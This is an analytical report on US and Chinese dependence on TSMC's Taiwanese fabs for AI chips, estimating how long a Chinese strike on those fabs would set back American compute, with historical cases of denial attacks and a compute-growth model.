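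Only one of TSMC's Arizona fabs makes chips so far. It has produced 4-nanometre chips in volume since late 2024, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and Apple expects more than 100 million from it this year for phones, tablets and watches. PolicyRisk's *TSMC Fab 21 Phase 2 (Arizona)*, a rough source, puts its output at 10,000 to 30,000 wafers a month. If a wafer yields about 500 phone processors, Apple's order would use up to 17,000 wafers a month, so iPhone chips probably take up much of the capacity at America's best-known AI chip plant.

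In July 2026, TSMC's Arizona plant produced its first processors for Nvidia's GB300 systems, but they had to be flown to Taiwan for packaging, as Saleem reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* (2026). TSMC began early construction of its first Arizona packaging plant only this year. The number of AI chips America could make without Taiwan is therefore limited by whichever is smaller, its capacity to make them or its capacity to package them, and its capacity to package the leading designs is close to zero.

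Nvidia's newest generation, Vera Rubin, is even more dependent on Taiwan because it uses TSMC's 3-nanometre process, which Arizona doesn't have yet. Rubin systems also rely on 150 Taiwanese suppliers, according to Sherry Hsiao's article for the Council on Foreign Relations. Companies that design their own chips to avoid Nvidia's prices depend on Taiwan too. TSMC makes OpenAI's first in-house chip, Jalapeño, for example. Taiwan's foreign minister, Lin Chia-lung, argued in November that the United States needs Taiwan at every layer of the AI industry (Voice of America, 2026). Lin has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is close to true for hardware.

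We therefore put *s* for the United States at nearly 100% in late 2026. Google, Amazon and AMD also depend on TSMC, and the exceptions, such as chips that Samsung makes for Tesla, are small by comparison.

### Arizona's plans to 2030

American dependence should fall, but slowly. TSMC has finished the building for its second Arizona fab and is installing equipment. It told investors in October that 3-nanometre production there would start in the third quarter of 2027, slightly ahead of plan, according to *台积电法说会* (张, 2026), a Chinese report on the call. PolicyRisk expects the fab to reach 50,000 wafers a month when full, about a quarter of TSMC's 3-nanometre capacity.

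The later fabs are less certain. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the third is due to receive equipment in September 2027 and that workers have begun preparing the site of the fourth. TSMC hopes to make 2-nanometre chips in the third by the end of the decade. It broke ground on the fifth on 4 December 2026, at a ceremony that the head of AMD (2026) attended, but gave no production date.

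President Trump put the investment at $365 billion that day. TSMC's official total is $265 billion, including $100 billion that it added in July. When an analyst asked for a timetable, TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, said it would depend on the market (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

The City of Phoenix expects Arizona to hold around 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2-nanometre and more advanced chips once TSMC completes the fabs it has announced. The estimate has no date, and TSMC may finish some of those fabs after 2030, so 30% is best treated as an upper limit for 2030.

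TSMC is also expanding in Taiwan, where it plans 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants over the next several years, against five or six overseas. In 2025 and 2026 it built or converted nine fab sections a year, up from an average of four, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. It also tends to start producing each new generation of chips in Taiwan. A14, the generation after 2 nanometres, should reach volume production in 2028, but TSMC hasn't announced a date for making it in Arizona. The United States could therefore have several working fabs in 2030 and still depend on Taiwan for its most advanced chips.

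Packaging may remain the tighter limit. Amkor, an American packaging company, is building a plant near TSMC's and plans to start production in early 2028. TSMC hasn't said when its own packaging plant will open or which chips it will handle.

### China's output and total compute

China makes few AI chips, and they are weaker than Nvidia's. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, compared the two sides in autumn 2025 in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*. Press reports implied that Huawei would make about 300,000 AI chips that year, somewhat above Heim's 200,000, and 600,000 in 2026. Nvidia was making about 5 million, each five or six times as powerful as Huawei's, and McGuire thought they might be ten times as powerful in 2026. On those numbers, Huawei's 2026 output would have a little over 1% of the computing power of Nvidia's.

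Published product plans suggest that the gap will widen. Huawei's best chip in 2025, the Ascend 910C, roughly matched Nvidia's three-year-old H100 in published specifications. Huawei didn't plan to release a better one until the end of 2027, by which time Nvidia expected to sell a chip 26 times as powerful as Huawei's.

McGuire had worked on policy towards China's chip industry and had some reason to find that the controls were succeeding. For simplicity, he treated every chip in his 2027 comparison as its maker's best. He and Schneider also left out other Chinese designers, such as Cambricon and Alibaba. Even if these choices made the estimate of China's share three times too small, the true share would be only 3 or 4%.

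China's share of installed compute is much larger. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI found in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their database of AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The database covered only a fraction of the world's machines, so these shares are approximate. McGuire said only that the United States had "well over 50%" of the world total.

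China has 15% of the compute but makes only 1 or 2% of it. The difference comes from chips it bought abroad, most of them Nvidia chips made by TSMC. Huawei's output has also depended partly on Taiwan, since TSMC made many of the processors in its earlier Ascend chips. Huawei obtained those processors in breach of the controls.

China's *s* is low largely because its own government keeps it low, which complicates the claim that China has little to lose. The 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong in November were about as many chips as Huawei was expected to make in all of 2026, and each was at least as powerful as a 910C. If Beijing let such chips in regularly, perhaps half of China's new compute would come through Taiwan. Beijing could therefore easily reverse the asymmetry, at least while Washington and Nvidia were still willing to sell.

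### Machines, memory and ordinary purchases from Taiwan

Chinese chipmaking also relies on imports from countries other than Taiwan. Nearly all of SMIC's DUV machines are foreign. ASML made about a third of its 2025 machine sales in China, partly because Chinese fabs were stocking up.

Memory may be an even tighter limit. An Ascend 910C needs eight stacks of HBM, so the 7 million stacks that Samsung shipped in December 2024 would supply about 875,000 chips. Once the stockpile runs out, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Changxin could make around 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 chips. Huawei has since announced memory of its own, which could ease the shortage if it can make enough.

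China's official targets are a poor guide to how fast this will change. The Made in China 2025 plan called for Chinese firms to produce 40% of the country's chips by 2020, but McCallion cites a congressional commission's finding that they produced 5.9%. Chinese firms have improved a lot since then, especially in ordinary chips, but they still lack the machines that are hardest to make.

Customers based in China, who still buy phone and computer processors from TSMC, accounted for about 9% of its revenue in 2025. This figure leaves out some of China's exposure, because TSMC counts an iPhone chip as an American sale even if a factory in China assembles the phone. It also includes some chips that are less exposed, because they come from TSMC's 16-nanometre plant in Nanjing, which missiles aimed at Taiwan wouldn't hit. *'Not afraid': TSMC brushes off mainland chip rivals amid AI boom* (Liu, 2026)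 reports healthy demand for that plant, but the plant would struggle to run for long without its parent company.

### Wafers and compute

Some comparisons count wafers, which can be badly misleading. McGuire calculated that Huawei would need about 200 million chips to match the computing power of Nvidia's expected 2027 output of 7 or 8 million. If a wafer has room for 80 of Huawei's processors, 30% of them work, and 75% of those survive packaging, each wafer yields 18 usable chips and Huawei needs about 11 million wafers. TSMC makes 17 million wafers of all kinds a year. If SMIC also kept half of its lines for phones, as McGuire assumed, it would need to make 22 million, more than TSMC's entire production. SMIC could therefore make more wafers with almost no effect on the balance of compute.

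AI processors need few wafers. One wafer might yield about 20 of Nvidia's large two-part Blackwell processors, so at 20,000 wafers a month, TSMC's first Arizona fab could in principle make almost 5 million a year, about as many as Nvidia produced in 2025. But the fab would have to divert capacity from Apple and other customers, and almost none of the processors could become finished chips today without Taiwanese packaging.

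### The gap from 2026 to 2030

The table brings these measures together. "P" marks a projection.

| Measure | 2026 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US: share of AI processors made in Taiwan | Over 90% | 80–90% (P) | 70–85% (P) |
| US: share of AI processors packaged in Taiwan | Nearly all | 90–95% (P) | 75–90% (P) |
| US: compute missing after a year without Taiwan, if compute would have grown 2.3-fold | 57% | 51–54% (P) | 42–51% (P) |
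| US: the same, if compute would have grown 1.5-fold | 33% | 30–32% (P) | 25–30% (P) |
| China: Huawei's yearly output of AI chips | 600,000 (P, from 2025) | 1.4–2.4 million (P) | 3–10 million (P) |
| China: computing power of that output relative to Nvidia's | About 1% (P) | 0.5–1% (P) | 1–2.5% (P) |
| China: installed compute relative to the US | About a fifth (early 2025) | Lower, unless imports resume (P) | Unclear |
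| China: lithography machines | Imported DUV, no EUV in production | Mostly imported DUV (P) | Mostly imported DUV, perhaps some Chinese EUV (P) |
| China: high-bandwidth memory | Samsung stockpile, some Chinese output | Mostly Chinese (P) | Mostly Chinese (P) |
| China: purchases from TSMC | Phone and computer chips, about 9% of TSMC's revenue (2025) | Smaller (P) | Smaller (P) |

The American shares are our estimates. Those for 2028 and 2030 assume that Arizona's fabs open roughly on time and that packaging follows a year or two later. For Huawei, we assume that output grows by 50 to 100% a year from 600,000. The comparison with Nvidia assumes that Nvidia's output grows by 25% a year and that its chips stay 26 times as powerful after 2027. The projections for 2030 could easily be several times too high or too low, particularly if China develops working EUV lithography.

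Even so, American dependence hardly changes before 2028, because the second Arizona fab won't start until late 2027 and has little packaging capacity to support it. China's dependence could fall sooner, especially if Beijing forbids Chinese designers to use TSMC. The gap in dependence therefore probably widens a little until 2027 or 2028 and then narrows, though it will still be far from closed in 2030.

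The share of compute the United States would lose depends more on how fast it adds compute than on the plants in Arizona. If its compute keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, losing Taiwan's supply in 2030 would deprive it of 42 to 51% of the compute it expected to have, a larger share than it would lose in 2026 under slow growth. An attack would cut the largest share between now and about 2028, or later if construction surged again before the Arizona packaging plants were ready. The absolute loss keeps growing because more chips are made each year and they are more powerful.

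China would gain less than these percentages suggest, because an attack could greatly narrow the American lead in compute without putting China ahead. If China had a fifth as much compute as the United States and lost nothing in an attack, the United States could lose 57% of its expected total and still have about twice as much as China. This assumes that China's compute would otherwise have kept pace. Huawei's output is only around 1% of Nvidia's, so China's compute would probably grow much more slowly and the American lead would be larger.

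### Ordinary chips in cars and weapons

Counting only AI chips misses part of the American loss. In the second quarter of 2026, 23% of TSMC's wafer revenue came from generations older than 7 nanometres. Chips for cars made up only 4% of its total revenue, or about $1.6 billion, but a car can't leave the factory without the cheap chip that controls its brakes. The consultancy AlixPartners estimated that the 2021 chip shortage cost carmakers $210 billion in sales that year, even though chip factories were still running.

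Weapons also need such chips, as well as some advanced ones. McCallion noted in 2022 that only TSMC and Samsung could reliably mass-produce the most advanced chips, including those that F-35 fighters need. Armed forces buy small quantities and can stockpile them, so they are most at risk in a long war that uses up missiles faster than factories can replace them.

As Thompson noted, China is expanding its own capacity for ordinary chips, and overseas customers have been moving orders to SMIC and its domestic competitors. TSMC is adding some capacity for these chips in Japan and Germany, which will help the United States and its allies. But for several years, an attack on Taiwan could leave American manufacturers dependent on Chinese companies for ordinary chips.

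### China's imports after an attack

After an attack, some of China's other imports would probably stop too, so a simple tally of its dependence on Taiwan would probably understate its losses. SMIC needs Dutch and Japanese machines, spare parts and engineers to service them, and Japanese chemicals. Captured Taiwanese fabs would depend on foreign supplies in the same way.

If those supplies stopped, Chinese fabs wouldn't all close at once, because they have stockpiles and China makes more of its own tools each year. Output would probably fall as machines broke down, and expansion would become much harder. China might lose much of its small domestic output of AI chips, as well as any H200s it was still buying. It imported about $385 billion of chips of all kinds in 2024, including memory from South Korea, and much of that trade would be at risk.

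This would hurt China's AI industry without helping America's. A Chinese leader who cared only about the ratio between the two countries' chip supplies might still accept it, since the United States would lose far more chips. But the case for an attack can't rely on the forecast that Huawei's output will double each year, because that forecast depends on a peacetime supply of machines.

### What a Taiwan conflict would cost

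Bloomberg Economics published the best-known estimate in January 2024. It modelled a war that draws in the United States, and combined the loss of Taiwan's chips with blocked shipping, broken trade between China and the West, and a financial panic. In the first year the war would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its output. Taiwan's economy would shrink by 40%, China's by 16.7% and America's by 6.7%. If China blockaded Taiwan without a wider war, China would lose 8.9% of its output and the United States 3.3%.

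In December 2022, the Rhodium Group, a research firm in New York, used a simpler method, adding up the business that a blockade would put at risk. The total was more than $2 trillion, including as much as $1.6 trillion a year in revenue for companies that need Taiwanese chips. It left out sanctions and any military response. Rhodium's total can't be compared directly with Bloomberg's, because Rhodium counted revenue at risk and Bloomberg estimated lost output.

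Neither study covered a strike on the fabs alone. If the fighting went no further and nobody imposed sanctions, China would lose much less than in Bloomberg's war scenario, because its ports would stay open and it could keep trading with Europe and America. Beijing would be optimistic to assume such restraint, because most of China's loss in that scenario comes from other countries' reactions, and an unprovoked missile attack on Taiwan would give them ample reason to react.

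In Bloomberg's war scenario, China would lose about $3 trillion of output in a year and the United States a little under $2 trillion. China would lose more of its economy, while the United States would lose far more AI compute. An attack makes sense for China only if its leaders value slowing American AI enough to accept the worse economic loss.

The estimates are also getting old. TSMC's revenue was $69 billion in 2023 and will be about $176 billion in 2026. More than 60% of it now comes from high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips. The largest American technology companies planned early this year to invest roughly $650 billion in 2026, mostly in AI. If all of that spending stopped and Bloomberg's figure included none of it, the American loss would rise by about two percentage points, to around 9% of output. A fall in AI companies' share prices could add to the American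 loss, but China's estimated loss is still nearly twice as large.

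## Estimating how long an attack would set a rival back

A denial attack can only delay a rival, because the rival starts rebuilding at once. People tend to overestimate the delay because they look at the damage to the factory. A wrecked factory can take a year to recover without delaying the rival's plans by a week, if the rival has enough of the factory's product in stock or can manage without it. The historical record mostly concerns this difference between the factory's recovery time and the delay to the rival's plans.

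### German ball bearings and synthetic fuel

In 1943 American planners looked for a small industry that German arms production couldn't do without, and they chose ball bearings. Nearly every machine with a turning part needs them, and about half of Germany's came from plants around one town, Schweinfurt. Their reasoning was much like Thompson's about TSMC.

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) traced the effects of the raids using German factory records and interviews with the men who had run the war economy. After the first raid, on 17 August, Schweinfurt's bearing output fell to 35% of its earlier level. A second raid on 14 October again did severe damage, but the Americans lost 62 of their 228 bombers and did not return for four months. The German government gave one official unlimited priority in requisitioning workers and materials, spread production over more sites, redesigned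 equipment to use other types of bearing, and drew on large stocks. Recovery was also easier because the bombs had damaged the buildings far more than the machine tools inside. By autumn 1944 output was back to normal despite further raids, and the survey found no sign that the attacks had measurably affected essential war production.

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who directed the survey's work on overall effects, later called such attacks "sadly useless" in Outlook India. Some Germans thought the target was a good one. In a 1945 interrogation reprinted in EUCMH's *Heavy Strategic Bombing Against Germany* (2022), one of them put ball bearings in the same class as the chemical industry, whose destruction he thought would have left Germany defenceless. Both views could be right, since the Allies never hit the bearing plants often enough to test the target's value.

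The Allies hit Germany's synthetic-fuel plants often enough to keep production low. Leuna, the largest, was partly running again about ten days after the first raid in May 1944, and it took 22 attacks over the following year to hold it to an average of 9% of capacity. Up to 350,000 people worked on repairing and dispersing the fuel industry. Even so, the synthetic plants' output fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September 1944, Germany used up its reserves in about six months, and whole armoured units stopped for lack of petrol. By contrast, the Americans hit the synthetic-rubber plant at Hüls only once as a primary target, in June 1943. It closed for a month and was back at full production after seven months.

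A single Allied attack set the enemy back by months, and stopping production for longer took a sustained campaign. To keep TSMC's fabs in Taiwan shut, China would have to damage them beyond repair in its first strike or fight a long war, striking again whenever TSMC got them working. Neither would stop the United States from building fabs at home.

### Three wrecked oilfields

Defenders wrecked oilfields in Romania in 1916 and in the East Indies in 1942 before an enemy could capture them. In 1991 Iraq destroyed Kuwait's oilfields as its army withdrew. All three cases show how quickly a determined owner can restore production after deliberate, thorough destruction. The Romanian and East Indies output figures below come from *The Prize*, Daniel Yergin's history of the oil industry.

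| Oilfields | Aim | Damage | Recovery | Later verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1916 | Keep oil from the advancing Germans | British-led teams wrecked wells and refineries and burned about 800,000 tons of oil | A third of 1914 output in 1917, 80% in 1918 | The German general Erich Ludendorff conceded that it had contributed to his country's shortages |
| Dutch East Indies, 1942 | Keep oil from Japan, which had gone to war partly to get it | Dutch and company crews wrecked many wells and refineries, but Japan captured a large refinery nearly intact | 40% of 1940 output in 1942, about 75% in 1943 | Bought about a year; American submarines later did more by sinking tankers |
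| Kuwait, 1991 | Disputed: revenge, denial or a smokescreen | Iraqi troops set more than 600 wells on fire | Fires out in about eight months, pre-war output after about two years | An environmental disaster, with little lasting effect on oil supply |

Kuwait recovered faster than many experts expected; they had thought the fires alone would burn for years. It had huge savings abroad and firefighting teams from around the world, and the fighting was over. Germany repaired the Romanian oil fields during a war and under a naval blockade, and it still hadn't fully restored them after two years. TSMC might have as much money and help as Kuwait did, but it could repair its plants in Taiwan quickly only if the fighting had stopped.

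The Japanese case is also relevant to the choice between destroying the fabs and isolating them. Wrecking the wells delayed Japan's oil supply by about a year, while sinking the tankers disrupted it for as long as American submarines kept up the attacks.

### Norwegian heavy water and the Osirak reactor

Attacks on weapons projects are closer to the attacks on chip supply that worry analysts, because the attacker wants to delay a future capability rather than cut off supplies to an army in the field. They are also rare. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, identifies arguably three focused attacks of this kind, in Norway, Iraq and Syria.

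The Norwegian target was a plant at Vemork that made heavy water, which German physicists needed for their reactor experiments. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos destroyed its heavy-water equipment and several months' worth of production. The Germans had the plant working again within months. After American bombers struck it in November, Germany gave up making heavy water there and tried to ship the remaining stock home. Saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it in February 1944, killing 18 people.

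This succeeded as an attack on a bottleneck. The Germans had wrongly ruled out graphite, the substitute that American reactors used, and they never replaced much of the lost supply. But most historians doubt that the loss delayed a German bomb, because the German army had decided in 1942 that a bomb would come too late for the war and had given up on a large programme.

Israel's June 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor has a better reputation. The former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak credited it with delaying Iraq by as much as 15 years. In 2005 the political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* that it had barely delayed Iraq. The French-supplied reactor, which wasn't yet running, was poorly suited to making plutonium. Estimates of how much it could make in a year ranged from 1 kilogram (the CIA) to 8 (Israel), and a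 bomb takes at least 5. French technicians at the site would probably have noticed any diversion, and France could then have stopped supplying fuel.

Iraq's actions afterwards are more worrying. Saddam Hussein brought back his leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned in 1979, and put him to work on a secret weapons programme. By Reiter's figures, Iraq's nuclear effort grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Iraq also hid it from international inspectors.

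Jeremy Tamsett makes the best argument on the other side. He points out that losing the reactor pushed Iraq from plutonium to enriching uranium, a harder route, and that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Reiter replies that Iraqi engineers hadn't solved several problems of bomb design by then, so Iraq wouldn't have had a weapon even with the reactor.

Braut-Hegghammer (2011), in *Revisiting Osirak*, used newer Iraqi sources and took a position between them. She found that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower technical path but also set off a covert weapons programme that hadn't existed before, and that ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a bomb. She and Reiter disagree about whether Saddam already had a weapons programme in 1981, but they agree that he tried much harder after the raid. Israel seems to have gained some technical delay but made Iraq more determined,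 and it took a later war to stop the Iraqi programme.

### Why some delays lasted and others didn't

Stocks mattered in nearly every case. Germany's stock of bearings kept its factories supplied through the worst months, but its fuel ran out because it was consumed in use. A stock of chips would protect a country much better than either, since using chips doesn't use them up. At any time, some chips have also been sold but not yet installed in a data centre. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 chipmakers had sold computing power equal to 20 million Nvidia H100s, of which perhaps 16 million were running, assuming that installation takes about three months. American compute would therefore keep rising for a while after the last delivery from Taiwan.

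Switching to substitutes would be harder for the United States than it was for German users of ball bearings. German engineers could redesign a machine around a different bearing, but moving an AI processor from TSMC to Intel or Samsung means getting it to work on a new manufacturing process, which takes years, as Stratechery notes. The United States would be more like the German physicists without heavy water, though American firms at least know what the alternatives are.

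Recovery depended on what survived, whether the attacker came back, and how much spare capacity there was. Much of German industry was running a single shift when the bombing began, which left room to make up lost production. Leading chip fabs already run day and night, so they could make up lost production of one chip only by making less of another. The Arizona fab that now makes iPhone processors, for example, could make AI processors instead, and Washington could order it to in an emergency.

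The last factor is the victim's reaction, which attackers have repeatedly underestimated. After the Allies bombed every known German aircraft plant in early 1944, production rose, partly because the shock led the government to take the industry away from the air force and run it properly. Braut-Hegghammer's policy brief suggests that the reaction to an attack on a nuclear programme depends on how advanced the programme is. A country that is just starting may decide that rebuilding isn't worth it, while one that has mastered the technology has the skills to rebuild quickly and powerful people who have invested too much to stop.

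This is only a hypothesis about nuclear programmes, but it fits the United States and chips well enough to worry Beijing. American firms already have the designs, the money and much of the equipment. A strike would turn American chipmaking from a subsidised industry into a war effort. It would also end the dependence on Taiwan that made the strike attractive, so China could use this strategy only once.

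### How long fabs take to recover

Recovery times after accidental damage give a lower limit for the delay an attack would cause. In April 2024 Taiwan had its strongest earthquake in 25 years. TSMC had over 70% of its equipment working again within ten hours and all of it before the end of the third day, according to TrendForce, a market research firm. Chen and Lin, writing for the trade newspaper DIGITIMES, put TSMC's loss after insurance at about $92 million. TSMC told Fortune (2024) that only a small number of tools were damaged and that its most expensive machines were unharmed. Because the fabs kept their power and remained structurally sound, the recovery shows how well TSMC copes with shaking but gives little indication of how long it would take to recover from a missile strike.

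Two accidents at one Japanese plant are more useful. The 2011 earthquake badly damaged the Naka fab of Renesas, a maker of chips for cars. Renesas took almost three months to restart it and about six to restore supply, even with thousands of workers lent by carmakers and other companies. In March 2021 a fire damaged a small part of the same plant. Renesas restarted production in about a month and regained full capacity in a little over three. In 2020 a fire at another Japanese chipmaker, Asahi Kasei Microdevices, did so much damage that the company had to ask other firms to make its chips.

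If a fab is beyond repair, the setback depends on how long it takes to build a new one. Wei, TSMC's chairman, said in January 2026 that this takes two to three years. In remarks that Stratechery quotes, he said the $52–56 billion TSMC planned to invest in 2026 would add almost nothing to supply that year and only a little in 2027, because the company was building for 2028 and 2029.

Wei was describing an experienced company working in normal conditions. TSMC's Japanese fab took a little under three years from the start of construction to volume production. The first Arizona fab took about three and a half. If the second opens on schedule next year, it will have taken nearly five years from its announcement in December 2022. An emergency programme could avoid delays from permits and labour disputes. But nobody has ever had to replace a dozen advanced fabs at once. Every project would compete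 for the same machines, cleanroom builders and experienced engineers, many of whom live in Taiwan and might be unable to leave.

We therefore expect damage like that Renesas suffered to set a rival back three to seven months. If the fabs were destroyed, we expect it would take three to five years to replace most of their supply and longer to replace all of it. If a blockade left the fabs intact, the setback would last as long as the blockade, plus the weeks or months needed to restart them.

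### A worked example

If a country's chip supply is cut off for three years, its AI falls less than three years behind, because the chips it already has keep running. A simple model shows how this works.

Suppose the supplied state starts with 1 unit of compute and would normally triple its stock in a year, with new chips adding 2 units. If an attack removes nine-tenths of the new supply, new chips add only 0.2 units, and the stock reaches 1.2 instead of 3. The state then has 60% less compute than it would have had otherwise, but still more than on the day of the attack.

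Now suppose that additions stay at 0.2 a year, and that the attacker starts with a stock of 0.1 and doubles it every year. After *t* years the two stocks are:

supplied state = 1 + 0.2*t*

attacker = 0.1 × 2^*t*

After four years, the supplied state has 1.8 and the attacker has 1.6. After five years, the supplied state has 2.0 and the attacker has 3.2. The attacker catches up after about 4.2 years.

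The attacker stays behind if supply comes back soon enough. If it returns after one year, the supplied state has 3.6 by the end of the second year and the attacker has 0.4. The gap keeps widening because the supplied state's stock triples each year while the attacker's doubles. The attacker comes closest when supply returns, with 17% of its rival's compute after an outage of one year, 50% after three and 89% after four. In this example, an attack puts the attacker ahead only if the outage lasts longer than TSMC says it needs to build a fab.

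We can also work out how far behind its own schedule the supplied state ends up. Let *R* be the length of the outage in years, *a* the compute it still adds each year as a share of its starting stock, and *g* the yearly growth factor before the attack and after supply returns. When the outage ends, the stock is 1 + *aR*. Without the attack, the country would have reached that level after ln(1 + *aR*)/ln *g* years, so:

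delay = *R* − ln(1 + *aR*)/ln *g*

With *a* = 0.2 and *g* = 3, a one-year outage causes a delay of ten months, and a three-year outage causes one of about two years and seven months. The delay is nearly as long as the outage because the few new chips added during the outage amount to only a few months of normal growth. The delay would be longer if the rebuilt fabs started slowly, as new fabs do, and shorter if companies had used the outage to design better chips and save money to buy them.

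### The same calculation with current figures

Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so tripling was realistic that year. Growth has since slowed a little, to 2.6-fold over the latest year as of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If the world's 20 million H100 equivalents grow 2.6-fold in 2026, the total will be about 52 million at the end of the year.

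Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That gives the United States about 37 million H100 equivalents and China about 5 million, or 14% of the American total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published earlier this year, counts China's chips source by source and estimates 2.8 million, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 1 million of those were in other countries' data centres, where China would surely lose access after an attack. The remaining 1.8 million are 9% of the 20 million sold by the end of 2025, which is close to Epoch AI's 10%.

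We assume the United States would lose 95% of its new AI chip supply, since nearly every leading chip passes through Taiwan. It would then add about 3 million H100 equivalents a year, compared with the 60 million it would otherwise have added in 2027.

China's growth rate is the hardest number to choose. Doubling every year would mean adding 5 million H100 equivalents in 2027 and 10 million in 2028. In a study of Huawei's plans, Epoch AI expects the company to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the combined computing power of only 880,000 H100s. That is just under 4% of Nvidia's output by computing power, more than the 1% or so that the 2025 press reports implied. But more than a quarter of the chips rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and the stockpile should run out this year. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in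 2028. Under very optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory, it might make 12 to 18 million in 2030.

An attack would also stop China from importing advanced chips and end most smuggling of new ones. Imports are China's quickest way to add computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculated that importing three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

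The table shows four possible paths after an attack at the end of 2026, in millions of H100 equivalents.

| End of year | US, supply never restored | US, Arizona takes over | China, doubling every year | China, optimistic domestic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 37 | 37 | 5 | 5 |
| 2027 | 40 | 40 | 10 | 7 |
| 2028 | 43 | 52 | 21 | 8 |
| 2029 | 46 | 82 | 42 | 16 |
| 2030 | 49 | 112 | 83 | 43 |

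For the last column, we assume that Huawei makes 1 million H100 equivalents in 2027 and again in 2028, 5 million in 2029 and 18 million in 2030, and that other Chinese designers add another 50%. For the Arizona column, we assume that TSMC's first fab there switches to making AI processors and that American plants can package them by 2028. At 5 million processors a year, each about 2.5 times as powerful as an H100, this fab would add roughly 12 million H100 equivalents a year. We then assume 30 million a year from 2029, as the second fab approaches full capacity. All these figures are guesses, and those for Arizona also assume that the fabs can run without their parent company in Taiwan, which they have never had to do.

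If American supply never recovered and China doubled its compute every year, China would match the American total early in 2030, a little over three years after the attack. That is sooner than in the simple example, because China starts with a larger share and the United States loses more of its supply. Under the optimistic forecast of Chinese output, China would catch up in 2031. Even that forecast assumes that Chinese fabs could keep importing machines and parts, which they probably couldn't. If their output stayed at the level forecast for 2027 and 2028, China would have about 11 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2030, less than a quarter of the American total even if the United States had restored none of its supply.

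The United States would also very likely restore some of its chip supply within four years. If Arizona takes over production as in the table, the United States has more than twice as much compute as China at the end of 2030, even on the optimistic forecast for China. China would need both an unusually long outage and unusually fast growth of its own to overtake the United States.

The delay to the United States would still be serious. Without an attack, the country would have about 97 million H100 equivalents by the end of 2027. With Arizona taking over, it would reach that total in the middle of 2030, two and a half years late. The formula gives a similar delay of nearly two years and ten months for a three-year outage with 5% of supply remaining.

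More production outside Taiwan would reduce the setback less than one might expect. Suppose that by 2030 the United States gets 30% of its new chips from outside Taiwan, roughly the best case in our earlier projections. By the same formula, a three-year outage would set it back about two years. Shortening the outage would help more than increasing the share of supply that survives, so spare packaging capacity and plans for switching fabs to AI chips might protect the United States better than another fab whose capacity is already committed to phone chips.

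### What the stock of chips leaves out

Measuring the loss in raw computing power may understate it. New chips are much better than old ones at running AI agents, which work through long tasks on their own. Epoch AI found that capacity for running them grew 4.6-fold in a year. If all new supply stopped, after a year the United States would have 62% less raw compute than it expected and 78% less capacity for running agents.

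Chips also wear out. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* reasonably ignores this when adding up the stock, because chips last several years and the stock has grown so fast that most of them are new. After an attack, the stock would start to age. If it had been growing 2.6-fold a year and every chip lasted exactly five years, 15% of the American stock would be gone after three years and 38% after four. These losses would matter little in a short outage but would make a long one considerably worse.

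The United States could offset part of the setback by reallocating its existing chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers, all of them American, probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran advertising systems, smaller models and other companies' products. In an emergency, the leading laboratories could outbid those users, or the government could direct the chips to them. OpenAI's compute has been growing about fourfold a year, so doubling a laboratory's compute would make up for about six months of lost growth. This could be done only once, and the companies that gave up their chips would suffer.

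We estimate that an attack in the next year or so that left Taiwan's fabs beyond repair would set American compute back by two to three years, and the leading laboratories by perhaps one and a half to two and a half. If TSMC could repair the damage, the delay would be months. China would probably have to keep attacking, or stop the United States from rebuilding elsewhere, to cause a delay of more than four years.

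## Writing the decision down as a game

If China destroyed Taiwan's fabs, both China and the United States would be poorer, and they might be at war. Two governments that foresaw this should prefer a deal. The United States could offer China chips, money or assurances that China valued as much as the attack. Anyone who expects an attack has to explain why the two governments couldn't agree on such a deal.

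### Why states fight when fighting is costly

The political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), illustrated this puzzle with two players dividing $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the full $100. War is then worth $30 to each player, so both prefer any division that leaves each of them more than $30. The cost of war creates this range of acceptable deals, and a higher cost widens it.

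A government may well expect to gain more from a war than it loses. Fearon argues that this doesn't explain the war, because the other side would normally rather concede something of similar value than fight. He found two convincing reasons why bargaining fails anyway: private information and commitment problems.

Private information causes trouble because each side knows things the other doesn't and has a reason to lie about them. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at 50%. Russia refused compromises that it might have accepted if it had known how good Japan's army was. If Japan had told the Russians its army was that good, they would have taken it for bluster, and explaining its war plan to them would have ruined the plan.

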